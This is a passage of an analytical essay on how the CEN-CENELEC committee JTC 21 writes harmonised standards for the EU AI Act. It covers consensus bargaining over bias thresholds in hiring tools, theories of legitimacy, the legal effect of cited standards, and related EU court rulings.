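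Confidentiality makes all this harder to check. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the organisations that take part. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which drafted the quality management standard. The Commission answered that the responsible department does not receive them directly and holds no documents showing who the experts work for, although seven of its officials are registered observers at JTC 21. Negotiators find it easier to concede a point in private, which is a fair argument for closing the meetings but a poor one for hiding who employs the participants.

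Confidentiality and formal rules can also favour people with private networks. While a draft is out for a vote, members cannot formally discuss it in official meetings or circulate positions through official IT systems, but a company with employees in ten national committees can still email them all.

The Commission counterbalances the companies' influence, even though its officials neither vote nor draft. A standard the Commission refuses to cite loses its main legal benefit, so its objections are hard to ignore. When it reviewed a working draft on cybersecurity and listed the improvements it required, the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite.

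### The October 2025 shortcut

By autumn 2025 many of the drafts were badly late. On 30 September the Technical Board postponed new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested drafts had been through their enquiries, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Two weeks later CEN and CENELEC asked for the small drafting group to finish the most delayed texts. They also allowed a draft that passed its enquiry to be published without a formal vote.

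Committees could already skip the vote, but ordinarily only if they accepted no technical changes after the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC explained that under the new measure, JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version of the standard, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

There is a good case for speed, and not only from industry's point of view. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk systems until standards and other support were ready. Under that plan, prolonged argument in JTC 21 would have made the people the rules protect wait longer. The amendment that took effect in July 2026 instead postponed the rules to set dates, the first in December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Delay is also harder on a trade union than on Microsoft. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies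 of deliberately slowing JTC 21 because they preferred to work through ISO. The package kept the 12-week enquiry, and CEN and CENELEC consulted organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment before adopting the package.

One argument against it is that those organisations have no vote and depend on comments, so they lose much of their influence if the committee can put off every comment until after publication. Another is that companies would meanwhile set up their procedures around the first version and have a reason to resist a second. The small drafting group creates a similar problem earlier, because the wider working group receives its text only "for information and final comments".

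The shortcut did not help EN 18286, because the draft failed its enquiry. It may have contributed to that failure. CEN already advised national bodies with technical comments to vote yes only if they could accept the draft without the changes they requested, in case the committee skipped the formal vote. The shortcut made skipping that vote more likely, which gave countries with serious comments a stronger reason to vote no.

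The dates also suggest that dropping the formal vote would save relatively little time. EN 18286 appeared 38 months after the Commission's request. Seventeen of those months passed before the work item was approved, and another 12 before the enquiry began. The formal vote took eight weeks. At most, the shortcut would have saved the 20 weeks between the end of the enquiry and the end of the vote, and JTC 21 used that time to turn a rejected draft into an acceptable one. The small drafting group at least addresses the longer delays, while dropping the vote saves less time and removes the main check on how the committee has handled comments.

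### A committee split over a threshold

Suppose 20 experts are writing a bias standard. Six want developers to look for a fairer version of any tool whose impact ratio falls below 0.80. Eleven, mostly from software companies, want no number in the text, and three don't mind. Under majority rule, the eleven could remove the number on the first day. Consensus gives the six more influence, because the eleven have to listen to them and try to meet their concerns.

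However, the six need to get the threshold into the text, while the eleven only need to keep it out. Suppose each round of meetings takes ten working days, and the leading advocate of the threshold is a trade unionist with 30 days left in her budget. The other five rely on her to prepare their case, whereas the companies can share the work among their staff for as long as necessary. After three rounds her budget has run out and the six's opposition is no longer "sustained". The convenor can then truthfully report consensus on a text without a number, even though nobody has persuaded or outvoted the six.

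If the first draft had included the 0.80 threshold, the eleven would have had to get it removed. They had the means to keep trying, but a deadline might have stopped them. In November 2025 JTC 21 adopted a calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. When time runs out, text already in the draft is more likely to stay, so a deadline helps the side that wrote it.

The experts might instead agree that "the provider shall set an appropriate threshold". The six could say that the standard requires a threshold, and a developer could set it at 0.10. Gornet concludes that standards bodies often avoid difficult value judgements by staying this general. She found that the Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused technical specialists who were already under pressure to deliver. She also warns that JTC 21's main standard on trustworthy AI may largely repeat existing legal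 and ethical requirements. A committee can also move an idea into an "informative" annex, which nobody has to follow. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 put its procedures for consulting people about fundamental rights in such an annex.

Delay can also hurt companies. Without a standard, they have to interpret the Act for themselves, and Smith notes that the Commission may write its own specifications if the standards bodies miss their deadlines. A company that expects the Commission to choose 0.90 may accept 0.80 instead. Companies have much less to lose by refusing to agree when no regulator is ready to step in, as with Do Not Track, a web privacy standard that its committee never completed.

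Consensus therefore best protects a minority that wants to block something and can keep attending meetings. A committee could help other minorities by deciding at the outset what the standard will contain if time runs out. For example, it could agree that developers must publish the impact ratio but that no minimum will apply. The six would then be sure of getting something, and the eleven could no longer get a text without any figure just by waiting. The experts would probably argue about that default too, but they would do so at the start, before the trade unionist had used any of her days.

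## Legitimacy: what could entitle such a body to decide

Suppose the 20 experts agree that developers must publish the impact ratio but need not meet any minimum. A woman rejected by a hiring tool might ask what entitled them to set no minimum. They could reply that they followed the rules on consensus, but she never agreed to those rules. She is asking whether the committee is legitimate, and following its own procedure doesn't settle that.

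### The right to rule

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines a legitimate institution as one that has the right to rule, which means the right to make rules and to penalize breaking them or reward following them. Social scientists also call an institution legitimate when people widely believe it has this right. A survey can measure that belief, but the institution may still lack the right.

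A legitimate institution gives people a reason to comply that doesn't depend on what they think of a particular rule. A developer who would have preferred another way to test for bias, but follows a committee's standard because the committee chose it, is treating the committee as legitimate. Adopting the standard because its testing method is good doesn't involve accepting the committee's authority, since the developer would do the same after finding the method in a textbook.

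Legality alone doesn't make a standards body legitimate. EU law recognises CEN and CENELEC, so they act lawfully when they write standards. But Buchanan and Keohane, writing about bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), reject the idea that an institution is legitimate whenever states have created it by the proper procedure. Some of those states are tyrannies with no legitimacy to pass on. Effectiveness isn't enough either. A dominant company could make all its suppliers test for bias by next month, but that would show only that it was powerful.

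The question of legitimacy applies even to a voluntary standard, because the standard can affect people who have no say in adopting it. Private associations usually have little power over their members unless the state backs them, as the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) notes in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*. A developer can ignore a standard, at least until customers demand a certificate or the law rewards compliance. A rejected job applicant, however, doesn't decide which standard the employer's supplier follows.

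*Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf, 2003) argues that the more important the interests a policy may override, the more justification it needs. Few people would ask who elected the committee behind a disc format. A bias standard can affect whether someone finds work, so the body that writes it has more to justify.

### Input, throughput and output

Scharpf took two kinds of legitimacy from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy requires decisions to come from the preferences of the people they bind. Output legitimacy requires decisions to serve those people's common interest by solving problems they cannot solve on their own. A policy that serves most people by abusing a minority lacks output legitimacy, so Scharpf counts constitutional rights and independent courts among its safeguards.

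Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process between input and output. It depends on whether that process works well, whether the people in charge answer for their decisions, and whether outsiders can see what is going on and take part. (She is not the Schmidt who wrote about bias standards with Davis.)

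| Kind | Question to ask of a bias standard | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Did the people it affects have a say, directly or through someone they chose? | Who voted, and who appointed them |
| Throughput | Was the work competent, open and fair? | Published membership, reasons for rejecting comments |
| Output | Does it reduce unjustified disadvantage without violating anyone's rights? | Error rates and hiring results before and after |

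A body that is weak on one of these can't simply make up for it with another. Schmidt accepts that good results may partly compensate for low participation, and the reverse. Throughput is different because people are unlikely to accept a bad policy just because the meetings were well run, but a corrupt or biased process makes them doubt even a good policy. Many of the proposed reforms of JTC 21, such as publishing who employs its experts, concern throughput. They would remove a good reason for distrust, but they wouldn't give applicants a vote or strengthen a weak clause.

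### The case for the committee

The argument for letting a multi-stakeholder body set rules on bias has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rules on AI bias require technical knowledge that legislatures lack.
2. Organisations can represent the people whom the rules affect.
3. Fair bargaining between those organisations and companies produces rules that all sides can accept.
4. Therefore, the body in which they bargain may set the rules.

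Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, defend a version of this argument, calling private standards a "second-best" solution. They think the best regulator, one that is democratic, expert, quick and cheap to run, is impossible, partly because these qualities conflict. They therefore compare standards bodies with existing governments, and conclude that standards bodies are better at experimenting, using expertise, keeping up with technology and working across borders.

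Judging these bodies against the alternatives is fair, and it makes the critics' task harder. Showing that companies have too much influence at JTC 21 isn't enough, because they may have just as much elsewhere. Mueller and Yoo cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did. Buchanan and Keohane also make comparison part of their test. In their view, there is reason to question an institution's legitimacy when a feasible alternative would bring much greater benefits and switching to it would not be too burdensome.

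### What experts know

Governments struggle to hire people who understand AI. Mueller and Yoo report private salaries of up to $800,000 for people with new doctorates. They add that a few generalists would not be enough, because medical systems and self-driving cars fail in different ways. Legislators can also misjudge how the technology will develop. The EU spent over a year drafting the AI Act around systems with a single use, then had to rework the draft when ChatGPT became popular.

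The point applies to bias too. A parliament that didn't know fairness measures can conflict might pass a requirement that no tool could ordinarily meet, a problem that a competent committee would notice.

But an engineer who can calculate that equalising selection rates would turn away 24 qualified people can't use engineering to determine whether that is worth it. Mueller and Yoo concede that benchmarks for bias involve value judgements about how much risk of discrimination is acceptable. Even the technical part may be less settled than the argument requires. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), which looked to older industries for lessons on AI standards, found that precise standards are difficult to write for discrimination and other non-physical harms.

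The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) summarises the philosopher Joseph Raz's more careful case for experts. Raz holds that an authority is justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A small developer, for example, already has a duty not to discriminate. If the committee's test finds proxies for ethnic origin that the developer would have missed, the developer has good reason to defer to the committee.

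Relying on expertise works well for finding proxies, but much less well for deciding whether wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant is worse than wrongly accepting an unqualified one. Someone who believes in moral expertise might say that this question has a right answer and that some people are better at finding it, but they would have to show that these people sit on standards committees.

Mueller and Yoo also reply that a well-designed standards body can be more than a meeting of engineers, because groups with different values can use it to negotiate what fairness should mean in practice. This is a better defence, but it no longer relies on expertise and instead depends on who is negotiating and for whom.

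### Speaking for applicants

An organisation can employ someone to follow a committee for years, which a person looking for work cannot do. A lawyer from an equality body who has read hundreds of complaints may well also represent rejected applicants better on hiring software than a member of parliament would. Voters choose a member for views on tax, schools and much else, and hardly any of them consider hiring software.

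Companies may not all want the same thing either. Mueller and Yoo point out that chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and firms that build applications have competing interests. An employer that fears being sued for discrimination might side with a trade union that wants stricter testing of the tools employers buy.

Understanding people's interests doesn't give someone the authority to act for them. Buchanan and Keohane divide accountability into three parts: a standard to meet, information about whether someone has met it, and the power to penalise those who fall short. A trade union member can read what the union did at JTC 21 and vote against its leaders. A rejected applicant who belongs to no organisation probably doesn't know that anyone spoke for her, and can't remove them if they did it badly. She can at least vote against her member of parliament, even if that person knows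 little about algorithms.

It also matters to whom an organisation is accountable. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Bank, which has long been highly accountable, but to its largest donors. A charity on a standards committee may similarly answer to the foundation that pays for its work. It may still do the work very well, and most such charities presumably care about the people they speak for. Their presence is good evidence that someone considered applicants' interests, but it isn't evidence that applicants agreed to the result.

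That weakens the strongest claim of a body that works by consensus. Scharpf traces the appeal of consensus to the Roman law maxim that people who consent to something cannot complain that it wronged them. The maxim covers the organisations that accepted the text, and perhaps their members, but not the woman whose application the tool rejected.

### What bargaining can settle

Bargaining is widely accepted as a legitimate way to settle important matters, such as pay and working hours between trade unions and employers. Each side is more likely to respect a deal it helped to make. Mueller and Yoo similarly expect that a company that contributed to a standard is less likely to treat it as a formality.

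Trade unions accept this but object to the kind of bargaining that standards bodies offer. Claes-Mikael Ståhl, deputy general secretary of ETUC, wrote *Democracy must set the standard* (Social Europe, 2024) in response to ISO plans for standards on AI and surveillance at work. He argues that standards bodies should not have unlimited discretion when fundamental rights are affected, and defends collective bargaining as the proven way to balance managers' and workers' interests over new technology.

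Such a limit is justified because a right belongs to its holder, so no one else can trade it away. Suppose a committee drops a test for bias against an ethnic minority in exchange for a more thorough test for bias against women. Every organisation present might think this a good deal, and total discrimination might fall, but members of the minority would still have lost some protection against treatment that the law forbids. Buchanan and Keohane similarly argue that global institutions lose their claim to support if they persistently violate the least controversial human rights.

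How hard a developer has to look for discrimination determines how much of it goes undetected. A defender of the committee could correctly say that the law has settled whether discrimination is allowed, so the committee bargains only over how developers should look for it. The defender could add that the law on indirect discrimination itself involves weighing an employer's aims against the harm. But weaker testing would still leave more discrimination undetected. Bargaining seems acceptable for protection beyond what the law guarantees, and for choices that leave everyone's rights equally secure. Exchanging one group's test for another's meets neither condition.

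Fair negotiations also don't help much if one side loses little by leaving. Suppose a standard could prevent any share of a tool's wrongful rejections, and stricter standards cost developers more. If the talks fail and nothing replaces the standard, the wrongful rejections all continue, so the applicants' representatives gain from any deal that prevents some of them. The companies might accept a standard that prevented up to 20%, because having one reduces their legal uncertainty. Any deal would then prevent between 0 and 20% of wrongful rejections.

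Now suppose the Commission will impose rules that prevent 60% if the talks fail. The applicants' representatives have no reason to accept less than that, and the companies can no longer avoid strict rules by leaving. The deal is at least three times as strict, although the people, seats and procedure are the same.

Agreement alone therefore shows very little. Scharpf observes that when governments negotiate, voters can reasonably ask only that the result serve them better than no agreement would. By that test, a standard that prevented 1% of wrongful rejections would pass in the first case. Buchanan and Keohane similarly argue that the consent of weak states in the WTO doesn't count for much, because staying out would harm them so badly.

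Mueller and Yoo deny that companies can leave so easily. They argue that if companies moved to a more lenient body while civil society groups wrote a stricter standard elsewhere, the public would notice and governments might step in. That sounds right for a company with a famous chatbot, but it is less convincing for a firm that sells software to personnel departments, since most job applicants have never heard of the firm.

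Mueller and Yoo also accept that bias standards may bring companies no immediate profit, and they rely partly on the threat of regulation and on existing discrimination law to get companies to adopt them. That legal pressure has weakened in the United States since they wrote, because the Office of Legal Counsel has declared the federal guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. Their defence of private standards therefore depends on a government willing to act, which makes it less of an alternative to regulation than it first seems.

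To bind people who weren't part of the deal, a standards body needs authority from something other than bargaining among its members, even if that bargaining is perfectly fair. Two neighbours can agree on a wall and share the cost equally, but they have no right to build it across a third neighbour's garden.

### Leaving it to legislatures and courts

The obvious source of legitimacy is an elected legislature, and some critics think legislatures and courts should make these decisions themselves. Ståhl writes that political problems need political solutions, and prefers that international agreements about work be made at the International Labour Organization, where governments, employers and workers all have seats. Corporate Europe Observatory's evidence of company influence at JTC 21 supports the same conclusion. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, argues that by using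 standards and conformity assessment, the AI Act risks relying too heavily on private governance, at the expense of democratic oversight and fundamental rights.

No standards body offers people either the electoral control they have over a legislature or the right to a hearing they have in court. Voters can remove legislators, and a new majority can repeal what the old one did. A court has to hear a person who brings a valid claim, even if she belongs to no organisation and most people disagree with her.

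The AI Act requires providers to look for bias, but doesn't say which measure to use or how large a difference is too large. The usual reply, that the legislature has already decided, therefore doesn't cover these questions. Davis and Schmidt describe this as outsourcing difficult normative questions to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. They report other commentators' argument that a standards body must either answer the questions itself, arguably without the legitimacy to do so, or seek a consensus that may be impossible.

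An unbalanced committee looks rather better than leaving these questions to developers and the courts. If the standards body refuses to answer them, the decisions fall to each developer rather than to parliament, and developers decide in private and probably choose whatever is cheapest. Courts will eventually correct some of these choices, but only after an applicant has discovered that software rejected her and has found the money to sue. A judge can decide that a particular tool discriminated, but can't easily tell developers in advance how many people to test it on.

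This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks standards bodies should stay out of the subject, but it doesn't show that legislators meant to hand the value choices to those bodies. Legislators may have left the wording open so that courts could apply it case by case, as they do with indirect discrimination.

Legislators can also revisit a question. Their postponement of the Act's rules on high-risk systems took about eight months from proposal to law, whereas the first of the requested standards took 38 months. Changing a date is much easier than writing a technical text, but choosing which error matters most is also a short decision, and one politicians are used to making. Legislatures do not need to write the test procedures themselves, and Mueller and Yoo are probably right that they would be slow to do so.

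The committee may also fail to settle what the legislation left open. In *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute thought it unlikely that either the Act or its standards would answer the hard legal and political questions. If a standard requires the developer to "set an appropriate threshold", parliament has passed the decision to the committee and the committee has passed it to the developer, who would have made it anyway but can now claim to be following a standard.

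### Two imagined bodies

The quality of a body is distinct from the quality of its work. Consider two hypothetical bodies, a Forum and a Panel. The Forum has equal numbers of members from companies, research, and organizations that represent workers and applicants. It publishes every draft and explains why it rejects a comment. Under its standard, developers should review their tools for bias and record their reasons. The Panel consists of eight specialists who meet in private and do not publish their names. Under their standard, developers must test for wrongful rejections in each group and fix what they find.

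Suppose tools now reject 300 of every 1,000 qualified applicants from a disadvantaged group. The Forum's standard would reduce that number to 280, and the Panel's would reduce it to 150.

The argument for multi-stakeholder bodies favours the Forum, even though its standard leaves 130 more qualified people rejected out of every 1,000. Whether that is defensible depends on why the applicants' representatives accepted the standard. They may have feared that a stricter one would make employers drop the tools and return to managers who were even more biased, which would be a sensible reason. Or they may have accepted it because the companies threatened to leave, in which case they had less bargaining power than the companies despite having equal seats.

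Someone who thinks only legislatures and courts should decide would reject both bodies. On a less strict version of this view, a body's legitimacy would depend on whether an elected legislature had given it its task and could take it back. The Panel might then have the better claim, if it had a clear mandate and the Forum had appointed itself. This is a problem for critics who object mainly to the number of company experts at JTC 21, because if authority comes from the legislature, a balanced committee without a mandate has no more right to decide than an unbalanced one.

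The philosophers also disagree. Raz's account favours the Panel, because developers who follow its standard will discriminate less. Philip Pettit, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, holds that a state can be illegitimate because of the way it imposes a just order. Applied here, his view would count against the Panel however many people its standard helped. Schmidt's account doesn't clearly favour either body, since the Forum's good process doesn't make up for its weak result and the Panel's secrecy casts doubt on its good result.

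The example also takes for granted that the Panel's standard cut wrongful rejections to 150, which outsiders could learn only if someone published the evidence. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution should be presumed illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information outsiders need to judge it. The presumption is reasonable even if the Panel's first standard is excellent, because one of the eight might take a job with a software company before it writes the second, and nobody outside would find out. The presumption also counts against CEN and CENELEC as long as they do not disclose who employs the experts at JTC 21, a practice the European Ombudsman has criticised.

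The best answer is to use the Panel's text without accepting its authority. Developers have good reason to adopt a standard that works, whoever wrote it, and a legislature that had seen the evidence could make it law. Neither adoption nor legislation would give the Panel a right to decide the next question. The Forum is the safer choice for a permanent arrangement, provided that elected officials can overrule it when it produces a weak standard.

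### Values for the law, methods for the committee

That suggests legislators should make the value choices and the standards body should work out the methods. Ståhl criticises ISO but thinks the AI Act gets the order right, because legislation comes first and then identifies specific matters for standards. Democracies already treat independent agencies this way. Scharpf explains that legislation usually lays down an agency's purposes and the means it may use, and that an ordinary majority can reverse the agency's decisions or end its independence.

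For hiring tools, the law might require that a qualified applicant's chance of selection differ by no more than five percentage points between groups, and the committee would decide how to test this. The division between these two roles becomes less clear once someone runs the test.

Suppose a developer tests a tool on 100 qualified applicants from each of two groups, and it selects 80 from one and 72 from the other. The gap is eight percentage points, but with samples this small, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from about 4 points in favour of the second group to 20 points against it. The committee has to choose a rule for such doubtful cases.

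| Rule for doubtful cases | Result for this tool | Who bears the risk of error |
|---|---|---|
| Pass unless the data show a gap above five points | Pass | Applicants |
| Fail unless the data show a gap below five points | Fail | Developers |

Under the stricter rule, even a tool that selected exactly 80 from each group would fail, because the interval would still extend 11 points either way. A tool with equal results would need about 490 qualified applicants in each group to pass, which many small developers could not find. The choice between the two rules may matter more in practice than the five-point limit that parliament debated, yet an expert could easily present it as just a point of statistical method.

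Defining "qualified" and choosing which groups to compare raise the same problem. Central banks face it too. The EU treaties require the European Central Bank to maintain price stability, but the Bank itself decided what rate of inflation counts as price stability.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a different division, which they call "ethical disclosure by default". Standards would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, and would leave the hard value choices to local stakeholders who have the legitimacy to make them. This suits a committee that can agree on what to measure but not on a limit, and it allows a hospital and an employer to reach different answers. It works best where the people affected have some local power, for example through a patients' council or a trade union. Job applicants are not yet part of the workplace, so the decision would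 probably fall to the employer, the party they need protection from.

The line between values and methods is therefore blurred but can still be useful. The law could settle the choices that are easy to foresee: which error matters most, how large a gap is tolerable, and who should bear the risk when the data are unclear. The committee would handle the rest. If its experts could not settle a choice on technical grounds, it would send the options back to the legislature, or to an authority that answers to the legislature, with an estimate of who would gain and lose from each.

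A legislature could not answer 50 such questions for every type of tool, so the committee would have to refer only the choices that made a large difference. Companies and civil society groups would argue about which ones those were, and a side that was losing in the committee would be tempted to call every technical point a question of values. This would cause some delay, but doubtful cases would at least be decided by people whom the rejected applicant can vote out.

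## Legal effect: when a private standard counts in law

Who makes these choices matters more once courts and regulators act on them. A developer who follows a weak clause in a bias standard gains little beyond marketing material if no law refers to the standard, but the clause can protect the developer from enforcement if a law requires regulators to rely on the standard.

### From advice to obligation

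A developer may follow a bias standard and still produce a hiring tool that selects 50% of men and 20% of women. The standard's legal effect determines what the developer gains from having followed it.

| Legal effect | If the developer follows the standard | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Purely voluntary | No legal advantage | No legal penalty |
| Evidence of reasonable care | A court may count it in the developer's favour | A court may ask what the developer did instead |
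| Safe harbour | The developer avoids a specified liability if it proves it met the conditions | The developer loses that protection but may still win the case |
| Presumption of conformity | Regulators must accept that the tool meets the requirements covered, unless they can show otherwise | The developer has to demonstrate compliance another way |
| Mandatory | The developer has met a legal duty | The developer has broken the law |

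The order is approximate. A regulator can rebut a presumption with evidence, whereas some safe harbours end a claim. A contract can also make a voluntary standard binding between a developer and its customer, but this rarely helps a rejected applicant, who is not a party to it.

Courts can treat compliance with a standard as evidence of care without accepting it as sufficient. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the forecast. Few tugs carried radios for that purpose, but the court held that a whole industry could fall short of what prudence required. Similarly, an AI developer could follow the same bias standard as all its competitors and still be careless.

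A law can also require companies to follow a standard. EU tobacco law, for example, requires manufacturers to measure tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide by ISO methods. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking objected that these methods understate what people inhale, because a smoker's fingers and lips cover tiny holes in the filter that a testing machine leaves open. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the requirement but held that such standards could bind the general public only if the EU had published them in its Official Journal.

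### From Article 10 to the Official Journal

The AI Act uses the presumption of conformity and leaves providers free to ignore the standards. For bias, the starting point is Article 10, which covers the data that providers use to train and test high-risk systems. Providers must examine that data for bias and take "appropriate" measures to detect, prevent and mitigate it. A provider can't tell from the Act whether collecting 500 more CVs from women would be appropriate, so the Commission asks the standards bodies to specify the requirements more exactly.

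The Commission's May 2023 request set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed it, and then missed the August 2025 deadline in a revised request, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Under the request, they must also report every six months on their progress and on how they have helped small firms and societal groups take part.

The European Commission advises JTC 21 and checks its work during drafting. About a dozen officials reviewed every draft in February 2025, the Commission told the European Ombudsman a year later. They found problems with the requirements' level of detail, the standards' scope and how the standards fitted together. The AI Office reviews each finished standard again, with support from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service.

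The reviewers use a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under it, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible, so that a provider can demonstrate compliance objectively. A clause that requires the provider to "set an appropriate threshold" would seem to fail both criteria. But under the same checklist, a standard should also avoid interpreting legal requirements, and a committee that sets a threshold has largely decided what "appropriate" means in Article 10. It is therefore hard to see how a bias standard could satisfy the whole checklist.

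The Commission also accepts limits on its role. It can refuse a standard that doesn't match the Act, but it has no power to change the technical content of one that does, provided the standards bodies followed the proper procedure. It could therefore reject a bias standard that ignored ethnic origin, but probably couldn't insist on a particular fairness measure if the committee had chosen another that also fitted Article 10.

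If the standard passes the review, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. An annex to the standard shows which clauses correspond to which articles of the Act. From then on, a provider that follows those clauses is presumed to conform to the corresponding articles. The Commission says this shifts the regulatory burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity.

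The provider still has to actually follow the standard, and for a hiring tool the Act lets it carry out its own conformity assessment. An authority can challenge the provider's claim of conformity by showing either that the provider skipped a step in the standard or that the tool breaches Article 10 even though the provider followed every step. The second will usually be much harder to prove, because the authority would in effect be arguing that the Commission cited an inadequate standard.

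A national government or the European Parliament can make that argument by lodging a formal objection. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. The trade union confederation ETUC, equality bodies and rejected applicants can't lodge an objection themselves. They would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so, and the Commission would then be judging a standard it had already approved.

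As a fallback, the Commission can write "common specifications", which give the same presumption. Article 41 allows this when, among other things, the standards bodies miss their deadline or their text does too little to protect fundamental rights. But in February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning any common specifications. It preferred to consider guidance to fill the gaps, but would think again if a finished standard proved inadequate. The standards bodies had already missed two deadlines, and the Commission's position gave companies in JTC 21 little reason to hurry or compromise.

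### The first citation

The mechanism has so far produced one AI standard. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had cited EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management. European Parliament Research confirms that the other AI standards were still in development.

Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Before JTC 21 finished its own text, the Commission assessed whether the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 could be used instead. It concluded that the two differed fundamentally in their concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system, and ruled the international standard unsuitable for Article 17. A company can still use ISO/IEC 42001 to organise its work on AI, but certification gives no presumption of conformity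 with the Act.

The citation of EN 18286 does little to address bias. A company that follows the standard can point to sound procedures for managing its compliance, but gets no presumption that its training data satisfy Article 10. There is also some doubt about whether the presumption covers Article 17, on quality management systems. The European Commission's revised request describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, but its reply to the Ombudsman treats Article 17 as something a standard can cover. A court might have to settle this if a provider's quality management system were challenged.

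The question has no practical effect yet, because the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't yet apply. The rules for the uses listed in the Act, including hiring, were due to start in August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, start on 2 August 2028. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, lists the missing standards among the reasons for the delay.

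EN 18286 took almost exactly a year from the start of its public enquiry to its citation, including a failed first vote. If the bias standard, prEN 18283, entered its enquiry in November 2026 and took as long, the Commission would cite it around November 2027. Providers of hiring tools would then have a few weeks to adopt it. If the draft passed its first vote, it could be ready by summer 2027.

Standards for the general-purpose models that power chatbots are further behind. The Act allows for harmonised standards on these models, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. The Commission points companies to a code of practice, which is a useful guide to compliance but gives no presumption of conformity.

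### Claims under other laws

The presumption applies only to the AI Act requirements that the standard covers. Article 10 is about data, so a standard that fully covers it might still not address bias that enters elsewhere, for example when an employer reads only the top 20 names on a ranked list.

It also doesn't settle a claim under another law. In the leading case, James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed stone that contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building cracked. The company paid for the repairs and sued the stone's supplier, Irish Asphalt. The contract referred to an Irish standard based on a harmonised European one, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to treat it.

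In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal has published its reference, so the Court can interpret it. But it held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the stone was of merchantable quality under the ordinary law of sale. The presumption existed to help construction products move freely across the EU, not to settle whether a seller had delivered what a buyer paid for.

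A discrimination claim is similar. Suppose a woman shows an employment tribunal that the tool selected 50% of men and 20% of women, apparently because it marked down career breaks. Under the EU's equality directives, once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. Here the employer would have to justify the lower marks for career breaks.

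| | Enforcement of the AI Act | Equality claim |
|---|---|---|
| Usual opponent | The provider of the tool | The employer that used it |
| Question | Did the provider meet the Act's requirements? | Did the rejection involve unlawful discrimination? |
| Who has to prove what | If the provider followed a cited standard, the authority must disprove conformity | If the facts suggest discrimination, the employer must disprove it |

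The same tool could therefore comply with the AI Act and still be found discriminatory under equality law. The provider's file might help either side, but it would not show that the job required an unbroken career.

She would have difficulty obtaining the figures. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected job applicant in Germany suspected discrimination and wanted to know whom the employer had hired and why. The Court of Justice held that EU equality law gave her no right to that information, but that an employer's complete refusal to provide it could count towards a presumption of discrimination. A good bias standard would make such cases easier to bring by ensuring that the figures existed, though it would give claimants no direct right to see them.

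A company that has followed an official standard can still face a claim for the result, which it might reasonably find frustrating. European legislators promised providers only a simpler way to prove compliance with one regulation.

### Public law behind a paywall

If harmonised standards are part of EU law, people ought to be able to read them. But standards bodies normally sell them and fund much of their work with the income. In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on testing for nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests.

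The General Court agreed with the Commission in 2021, but the Court of Justice overturned that judgment in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024). The Court of Justice held that the four standards formed part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public interest in free access to the law overrode the commercial interest in charging for it. It recognised that a company may have no realistic alternative to following a standard that is officially voluntary. The people a standard protects also need to read it to check whether the company has complied.

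The ruling concerned finished standards that the Commission had already cited, not the documents that would show how a committee reached its text, such as drafts, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argues that a draft isn't law until it is cited, because it has no legal effect before then, and that minutes never become law. It infers that the ruling can't create an overriding public interest in publishing them, and that it must refuse access because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially.

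The first part of this seems right, but the inference is weaker because the EU's law on access to documents doesn't limit the public interest to reading the law. People may also have an interest in learning who influenced a text before it acquires legal force, when they can still object to it. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, made the narrower point that the Court took no position on such documents.

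The minutes of a standards committee can also matter after its standard is cited. A court might have to decide, for example, whether bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" means unwanted by both or by either. Judges interpreting a statute can read published records of how legislators debated it, but the equivalent records for a harmonised standard are not public.

Neither ruling decided whether a court could strike down a harmonised standard for violating fundamental rights. The Court has claimed the power to interpret harmonised standards, which it treats as law partly because the Commission monitors them. If the Commission cited a standard that permitted discrimination, challenging the citation would probably be safer than challenging the standard itself.

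### The Ombudsman's inquiry

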